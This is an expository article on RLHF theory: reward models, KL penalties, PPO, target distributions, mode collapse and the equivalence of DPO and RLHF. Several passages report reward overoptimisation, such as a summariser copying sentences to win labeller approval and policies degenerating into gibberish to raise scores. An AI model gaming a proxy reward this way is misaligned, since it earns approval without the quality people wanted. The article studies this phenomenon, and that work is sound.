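# Which parts of reinforcement learning are essential for aligning language models from feedback

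## The standard recipe for training on feedback, and what counts as an essential part

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about Germany and Italy. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained using the method.

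The usual recipe includes written demonstrations, a network that scores responses as a human would, a second network that predicts those scores, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a cap on the size of each update. Some of these parts came from research on simulated robots and video games, where the learning problem was quite different, so language models may not need all of them.

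### From demonstrations to a score

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the pretrained model to predict those responses token by token. The best-known example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors.

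The developer next builds a dataset of preferences by sampling several responses to the same prompt and asking people which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Developers chose comparisons over scores for practical reasons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that good labellers often used the scale differently from one another and that scores drifted as the model changed.

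A reward model turns these choices into a number. It is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

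Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%, and adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is now the response the labeller chose. The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the other, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the order is wrong.

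The formula makes the strong simplification that all labellers judge responses on one common scale, with some noise. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied the training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. The score used in the rest of training is therefore a rough guide to what any one person wants.

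### The objective, and what KL divergence measures

In the last stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. The model in training is the policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy from before this stage is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

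$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

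This distance is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ziegler and colleagues let one of their policies move 10 nats from its reference, which means that its typical response became about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) more probable than before. The change is less drastic than it sounds, because any particular 24-token continuation is very improbable to begin with.

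KL divergence is not symmetric. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written summaries and estimated the divergence in both directions. It was 0.12 nats when averaged over samples from the original model and 0.55 nats when averaged over samples from the fine-tuned model. The RLHF penalty uses reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own samples. It penalizes a policy heavily for producing text to which the reference model gives almost no probability, but only lightly for no longer producing most of what the reference model would have written. The exact solution to the RLHF objective is a reweighted version of the reference model, and much of the theory starts from that solution.

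### The policy gradient, and what PPO adds

The difficulty is in following the slope of this objective. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, and because text consists of discrete tokens, ordinary differentiation cannot pass from the score back through the sampled words to the weights. The policy gradient gets around both problems with one identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. Writing $R$ for the reward and $\theta$ for the weights,

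$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a batch of responses is enough to estimate it. Each response becomes more probable in proportion to its reward. Setting $R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ includes the penalty. This $R$ depends on the weights, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.

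The gradient estimate is noisy. If every reward is positive, the update raises the probability of every sampled response, and only the differences between rewards distinguish better responses from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, removes much of the noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This basic method, with or without a baseline, is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992.

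Early RLHF work used a more elaborate relative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had designed for control problems. It treats each token as a separate action. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward still to come from each partial response, and the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted, the advantage $A$, replaces the raw reward. PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several updates. After the first update the samples no longer come from the current policy, so PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the batch, and clips that ratio:

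$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by 20% within the batch, and stops rewarding decreases for a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy's movement, but clipping limits only the step taken on each batch, and many small steps can still take the policy far from the reference model. The KL penalty limits that total distance.

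Clipping mattered a great deal on simulated robotics tasks. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven of them and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty it was −0.39, worse than random, largely because of a very poor result on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO beat two rival methods on 30 when measured by reward over the whole of training, but on only 19 when measured by performance at the end, so part of its advantage was that it learned faster.

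These policies began from random weights and had to discover, over long sequences of actions, what earned any reward. Gradient estimates in that setting are very noisy, and one oversized update can ruin a policy. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that a fine-tuned language model is in a different position because it already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. They also argue that the critic has no true intermediate rewards to track, since the reward model scores only the complete response. PPO needs a lot of memory because it typically keeps four large models loaded (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic).

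### Where the feedback comes from

The mathematics doesn't require the score to come from people. A second language model can choose between responses instead, which is cheaper and faster. Some tasks need no learned reward because a verifier can do the scoring. A verifier is a program or fixed rule, such as a unit test for code or a check of the final answer in mathematics. Lambert describes training on verifiable rewards as the newest of the main methods that developers apply after pretraining.

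No optimiser can correct flaws in human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers suspected that labellers checked for it as a quick way to judge accuracy. The policy did well on feedback that did not measure what the researchers wanted.

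### Why the early papers included a KL penalty

The penalty has the least settled purpose of any part, and three successive OpenAI papers justified it differently. Ziegler and colleagues, who applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, gave three reasons. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many responses. It also keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are valid. When the task was to continue a story in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task's definition, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the first two reasons. Ouyang and colleagues gave only one, which was to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Overoptimisation is the stage of training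 at which the score still rises while real quality falls.

Two results from Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work suggest that the penalty keeps the text fluent while the reward steers its content. When they rewarded positive sentiment with no penalty, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus gave similar gibberish, so the penalty must have done more than spread out the probability. In another run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but the content was sexually explicit whatever the opening, because labellers had instructions to rate such text lowest.

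### Three senses of "essential"

The reasons given for the KL penalty differ in kind, and the same differences apply to every other part of the recipe.

A part can be essential to defining the goal, meaning that removing it would change which policy is best. This can be checked on paper. The source of the reward meets this test. So does the KL penalty in the sentiment task, because the score did not measure coherence, and without the penalty even a perfect optimiser would have produced incoherent text. The critic and the clipping do not meet it, since neither appears in the objective.

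A part can be essential to reaching the goal even with perfect feedback. Suppose an evaluator could score any response correctly, and both scores and samples were unlimited. Training would still need a way to turn scores into weight updates. With a policy gradient, it would also need a starting policy that sometimes produces good responses, because the method can only reinforce responses the policy already samples. It would not need a reward model, because the evaluator could score every response directly.

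Finally, a part can be essential in practice, where feedback is imperfect and data are finite. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million responses but had at most 60,000 human labels for a task, so they used a reward model to score the responses. They tested this approach with a sentiment classifier standing in for the human, and a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices worked nearly as well as direct access to the classifier. The critic and clipping are also essential in this sense because they save samples, though clipping only has an effect when a batch is reused, since the ratio $\rho$ always equals 1 on a fresh batch. The KL penalty belongs in this category too, this time as protection against a reward model's mistakes.

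So a part may be essential for one task and unnecessary for another. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, that many developers who train on verifiable rewards now turn off the KL penalty entirely. One might expect this if a correct answer is most of the goal and the verifier makes few errors, but it is little evidence about whether the penalty is needed to train a model to be tactful.

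### What each kind of evidence can establish

There are three kinds of evidence on these questions. The first is theorems, which can settle whether a part is essential to defining the goal, and sometimes whether it is essential to reaching that goal, but only under their assumptions. For RLHF, these often include that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that the optimiser finds the best one. If labellers disagree a quarter of the time, such a theorem is still true, but it may not apply to a given system.

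An experiment that removes one part of the recipe shows whether that part matters in practice, but only for the models and tasks tested. The robotics result above is clean and large, yet it may not carry over to language models at all. Even within one study, the answer can change with the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared labelling the policy's newest samples throughout training with labelling only the original model's samples. The choice made no difference for style, but for summaries labellers preferred the policy trained on fresh labels, though they caution that results varied considerably between runs.

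A published recipe can show that a combination of parts works without showing that every part contributed. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. These results don't establish that the critic, the clipping or the penalty helped, since developers also keep parts out of habit or because testing their removal would be expensive. Recipes that leave a part out are more informative, because one capable model trained without a critic is enough to show that a critic is not always necessary.

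## Theory: the distribution that a KL-penalised objective aims at

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the third response, however improbable it is under the reference model. Expected reward is the average of the scores weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it reaches 2 only if the third response has probability 1. The same reasoning applies to any number of responses. If several tie for the top score, any split of the probability among them is equally good.

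*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this outcome "distribution collapse". Better exploration would not prevent it, because the optimum stays the same however thoroughly training searches the possible responses. A more accurate reward model would not prevent it either. Even if the third response really is the best, a developer may not want a model that can produce nothing else. The proof concerns the optimum, which real training usually doesn't reach, but the paper cites studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent or less varied.

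### Deriving the target

With the penalty included, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The second form only moves the reward inside the logarithm. Its denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing by the sum, $Z$, gives the target distribution:

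$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Putting $\pi^*$ back into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. The reverse KL to $\pi^*$ is a different divergence from the penalty, which measures distance from the reference model.

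For the three responses at $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.70 \times 1$, $0.25 \times 2.72$ and $0.05 \times 7.39$, or 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. They sum to 1.75, and dividing each by this sum gives the second row below.

| | Response scoring 0 | Response scoring 1 | Response scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Target, $\beta = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Target, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
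| Target, $\beta = 0.1$ | under 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

At $\beta = 1$ the target scores 0.56 on the penalised objective, and the unchanged reference model scores 0.35. A policy that always gives the third response scores −1.00, because its reward is 2 and its divergence from the reference model is 3.00 nats.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, since it sums over every possible response. But $Z$ cancels from the ratio between any two responses:

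$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Only gaps between rewards matter here, and those are all that a reward model learns from comparisons.

The result is older than RLHF. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits the formula to a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the objective to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007. Dymetman also notes that the equivalence still holds when the policy is restricted to a family of distributions, such as those that one network can represent. The best policy in the family is then the one nearest to $\pi^*$ in reverse KL, though it may still be far from $\pi^*$.

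The formula also shows why an entropy bonus cannot replace the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the negative of the KL divergence is the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's responses. An entropy bonus keeps only the entropy, so the target becomes proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ and no longer depends on the reference model. Almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, so this target puts most of its probability on gibberish unless the reward model scores such strings very low. That probably explains the incoherent text that Ziegler and colleagues got when they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus.

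### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule updates a prior distribution by multiplying it by the likelihood of some evidence and rescaling. The target has this form, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues make the parallel exact by defining an event, roughly "this response is good", whose probability given the response is $e^{r}$. Rewards must then be zero or negative. If they have a maximum, subtracting it from every reward meets this condition without changing the target.

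Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the response being inoffensive, and $Z$ is the probability that the reference model gives an inoffensive response. The penalised objective is a lower bound on $\log Z$. Raising this bound is variational inference, a standard technique for fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior that we cannot compute directly.

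Halving $\beta$ squares the likelihood, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice. In the example, applying the $\beta = 1$ update a second time turns 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 into 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. But a score fitted to people's preferences is not a measured log-likelihood, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how many times to count it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings like $\beta$.

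They value the Bayesian reading mainly because it separates the choice of which distribution to aim at from the choice of how to reach it. A project can fail because its target misdescribes what people want, or because the policy ends up far from a good target. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to specify a target. For a rule such as "never swear", a developer could instead assign zero probability to every response that contains a swear word and scale up the rest in proportion.

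The reverse construction works as well. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a case in which a reward equal to the log-ratio between a desired distribution and the reference model makes the desired distribution the exact target. With the ratio scaled by $\beta$, the same trick works for any distribution that gives no probability to responses the reference model rules out. So the penalised objective places almost no limit on what a developer can aim at, and the difficulty lies in finding the right reward. (Solving the target formula for the reward leads to DPO, and a prompt can also serve as evidence about which response is wanted.)

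### Ways of reaching the target

The policy gradient minimises reverse KL to the target. Lambert gives the usual account that minimising reverse KL can concentrate probability on one high-reward region, while minimising forward KL spreads it over all the target's main regions.

Distribution matching by forward KL averages over samples from the target instead of the policy. The algorithm can't sample from the target directly, so it samples from the policy and weights each response by $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, which requires an estimate of $Z$. The update looks like a policy gradient with this ratio in place of the reward, but it does not maximise the expectation of any fixed reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), concludes that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF and includes it as a special case.

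Rejection sampling leaves the weights unchanged. It draws a response from the reference model and accepts it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Accepted responses follow the target exactly. In the three-response example, this takes about 4 draws per accepted response at $\beta = 1$ and about 10 at $\beta = 0.5$, and the number grows quickly as good responses become rarer. A developer can do this sampling once and fine-tune a model on the accepted responses. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a pass-or-fail verifier, this fine-tuning amounts to minimising forward KL with a fixed set of samples from the starting model.

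Best-of-n is simpler still. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, but the resulting distribution generally differs from the target. With $n = 4$, the three responses have probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, which give an average reward of 0.95 and a divergence of 0.46 nats from the reference model. A target distribution with $\beta \approx 0.81$ has the same average reward at a divergence of 0.40 nats. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for a single output with no tied rewards, best-of-n matches the target exactly only if the rewards follow one particular exponential distribution under the reference model.

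They also show that the gap per token vanishes for very long responses if each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and the total reward is a sum of local rewards. But the required $n$ grows exponentially with length. By their formula, moving 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens takes about 22,000 samples. Few reward models score text as a sum of local parts, so the result supports best-of-n only as a rough substitute.

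*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes choosing among the $n$ responses at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, instead of always keeping the best as best-of-n does. The divergence from the target then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ten samples guarantee a divergence below 0.03 nats at $\beta = 1$, but the same guarantee at $\beta = 0.1$ requires about 200,000.

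For tasks with many steps, Monte Carlo methods can discard weak attempts before they finish. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that outsiders can query but not retrain. The method runs several attempts in parallel, uses a separately trained network to predict the remaining reward, and periodically replaces unpromising attempts with copies of promising ones. On simulated tasks in online shopping, science and crafting, it beat prompting. With enough computation, it also beat group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the average of a group and needs no critic.

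The target distribution is therefore defined independently of the policy gradient, and one can sample from it, exactly or approximately, without changing the language model's weights. Training reduces the computation needed for later use, whereas sampling methods must repeat their extra computation for each new prompt.

### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They present a "double dissociation" in which reward maximisation without KL minimisation produces degenerate text, while KL minimisation without reward maximisation works well. Their example of the second case is generative distributional control, a forward-KL method with results comparable to those of KL-penalised training. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises divergence.

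The comparison omits a third case, in which training minimises divergence without any reward information. The target is then the reference model, so training changes nothing. Generative distributional control does use feedback, by building it into the target. The argument therefore shows that feedback need not take the form of a quantity to maximise, but not that feedback is any less necessary. No experiment on the KL-penalised objective can reveal whether reward maximisation or divergence minimisation was responsible for the results, because the identity above makes them two descriptions of the same function.

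A more serious difficulty is that the target itself can be collapsed. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that at the low penalties common in practice, a policy that matches its target perfectly may still have almost no variety. This is because the probability ratio between two responses grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, a setting the paper gives as an example, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by about 22,000. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that at $\beta = 0.1$, a strategy with 5% of the reference probability and a one-point lead in reward takes at least 99.9% of the target probability.

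*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps nonzero probability under the target. Both results are correct, but a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear in a few hundred samples. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) offers a better measure, the effective number of distinct correct solutions, calculated as the exponential of their entropy. By this measure, a model collapses when it concentrates probability on a few of the correct answers, but not when it moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

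If two correct answers earn the same reward but the reference model gives one a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.05, the target distribution keeps that five-to-one ratio at every value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of good but rare responses, in this example by $\beta \log 5$, so that the target gives both answers the same probability. They report that this improved diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

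Training can also avoid collapse without a KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome, so that training produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This contradicts the narrow claim that reinforcement learning needs a KL penalty to avoid degenerating, but it fits the broader claim quite well, because "in proportion to reward" is itself a target distribution.

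Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that they take the reward as given, although a reward model is only a proxy, and that they cannot explain why average reward in another group's experiment rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Part of the answer follows from the target formula. When the penalty is strong, the gain in reward is approximately $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the divergence is approximately $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards under the reference model, so the gain is approximately $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites later work that established a square-root law as an upper bound. Neither result explains why policies partway through training, which have not reached any target, should follow the same curve.

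### Yes-or-no rewards and a target out of reach

Many verifiers return only 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman's analysis of this case finds that the target distribution is desirable but that KL-penalised training is a poor way to reach it. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, however varied its answers. The penalty favours the policies closer to the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Of all the policies that are always correct, this is the closest to the reference model. For example, if five responses have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 and only the first three are correct, the filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44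 and 0.36.

For any positive $\beta$, the share of correct answers under the target is

$$\mu = \frac{A\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

where $A$ is the share under the reference model. To aim at 90% correct, a developer needs $\beta = 0.23$ if the reference model is right 10% of the time, but $\beta = 0.45$ if it is right half the time. A single value of $\beta$ therefore means different things for different models, and Dymetman suggests choosing $\mu$ instead.

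The standard objective cannot aim directly at the filtered model, although that would be the natural target. A language model gives some probability to every response, including wrong ones, while the filtered model gives wrong responses zero probability. The reverse KL from any such policy to the filtered model is therefore infinite and cannot be used to rank policies. Forward KL does not have this problem, because it averages only over correct answers.

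Lowering $\beta$ step by step brings the target closer to the filtered model, but the trained policy may not get closer to it. The objective is the policy's share of correct answers minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model, so when $\beta$ is small, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. A network that could represent the filtered model exactly would still score best by doing so. Dymetman argues that most networks can't represent it exactly, whereas giving one memorised answer is easy.

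A toy experiment with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, shows the effect. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which holds for 9 of the 27 sequences and about 35% of the starting model's output. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it cannot fully represent the rule. Exact optimisation put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at $\beta = 0.2$, and 97% on 000 alone at $\beta = 0.1$.

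The best policy by the forward-KL measure kept its variety in this experiment but was correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the starting model. Limited capacity was only part of the problem. When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model, gradient descent still collapsed at small $\beta$. Starting from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, so the path of training matters as well as the objective.

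Kruszewski, Dymetman and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs checked by the program Lean. They trained it to match the filtered model, using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Versions trained near the reverse end matched policy-gradient methods on the chance that a single proof is correct. Versions nearer the forward end gained less on that measure but were the most likely to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. The model trained by GRPO without a KL penalty did well on the first attempt, but the starting model overtook it once each had 16 attempts. These results support the second half of the double dissociation, since distribution matching worked without ordinary reward maximisation, though the evidence comes from one model and one task. They also qualify the first half, because training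 without a KL penalty made the policy much better at producing a correct proof, even though it reduced variety.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the divergence, and GX-Chen and colleagues to the target. Which explanation is right depends on the rewards. If some acceptable answers score higher than others, a small $\beta$ concentrates the target on the highest-scoring ones, and a better optimiser will only reach that target faster. If all correct answers score the same, the target preserves the reference model's variety among them, and any further loss must come from training or from the limits of the network.

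### When one good answer is enough

Variety has little direct value to someone who wants one correct proof or one accurate translation. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this objection in a footnote, and Hwang and colleagues note that a user may want only the single best attempt, even though their method is built to sample from the whole target. On a small model trained for mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one, and suggested that the forward version kept more randomness than the task could use. However, both penalties were measured from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising forward KL to the target, so the result is little evidence about distribution matching.

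Korbak and colleagues reply that the full distribution is useful even then. It shows how uncertain the model is, and in translation and question answering, methods that compare many samples often beat the single most probable output. Collapse leaves no different samples to compare. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. Lean could check the proof, but without a verifier, getting the same answer 16 times from a collapsed model is no more evidence that it is correct than getting it once.

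## Theory: when a separate reward model adds nothing

The target formula gives the best policy for a given reward. It can also be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy is best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses the rearranged formula to train language models on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF, the separate reward model is not essential.

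### Deriving DPO

Taking logarithms of the target formula and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the earlier example with three responses scoring 0, 1 and 2, the log-ratios between the target at $\beta = 1$ and the reference model are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. Each is the original score minus 0.56, which is $\log Z$.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which both scores contain, cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves a scaled log-ratio as the score of a response:

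$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

If a labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the DPO loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with a log-ratio in place of the score. Training needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of comparisons, and it draws no samples from the policy.

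Each update pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, weighted by how badly the log-ratios misorder the pair. The weight is 0.05 for a pair in the right order by 3 points and 0.95 for a pair in the wrong order by 3 points. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

Using log-ratios as scores does not limit which preferences the method can express. If two rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward differs from some log-ratio of this form by only such an amount.

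### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions DPO and RLHF end at the same policy. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the language model can represent, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. The main condition is that the two sets match, so that $\mathcal{R}$ contains exactly the rewards that one can read off the policies in $\Pi$. Write $L(r)$ for the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward $r$ on the comparisons, and $\hat r$ for the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ with the lowest loss. Then, with $\beta = 1$,

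$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\max}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\} \;=\; \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\min}\; L\!\left(\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

The left side is RLHF and the right side is DPO, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. The theorem also assumes that both optimisations are exact and that the best of all possible policies lies in $\Pi$. A companion theorem drops the reference model, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, and does not need the assumption about $\Pi$.

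The proof takes two steps. Both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward, $\hat r = \log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting this reward into the target formula gives $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times e^{\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$. The reinforcement learning stage therefore uses a lot of computation to recover a policy that the first stage had already determined.

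Swamy and colleagues also argue from information theory. The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about its source. In RLHF, the comparisons determine the reward model, which then determines how the policy changes. The policy therefore can't have more information about people's preferences than the comparisons contained, and training a reward model first can lose some of it. Fresh samples from the policy add no information about preferences if their scores come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons.

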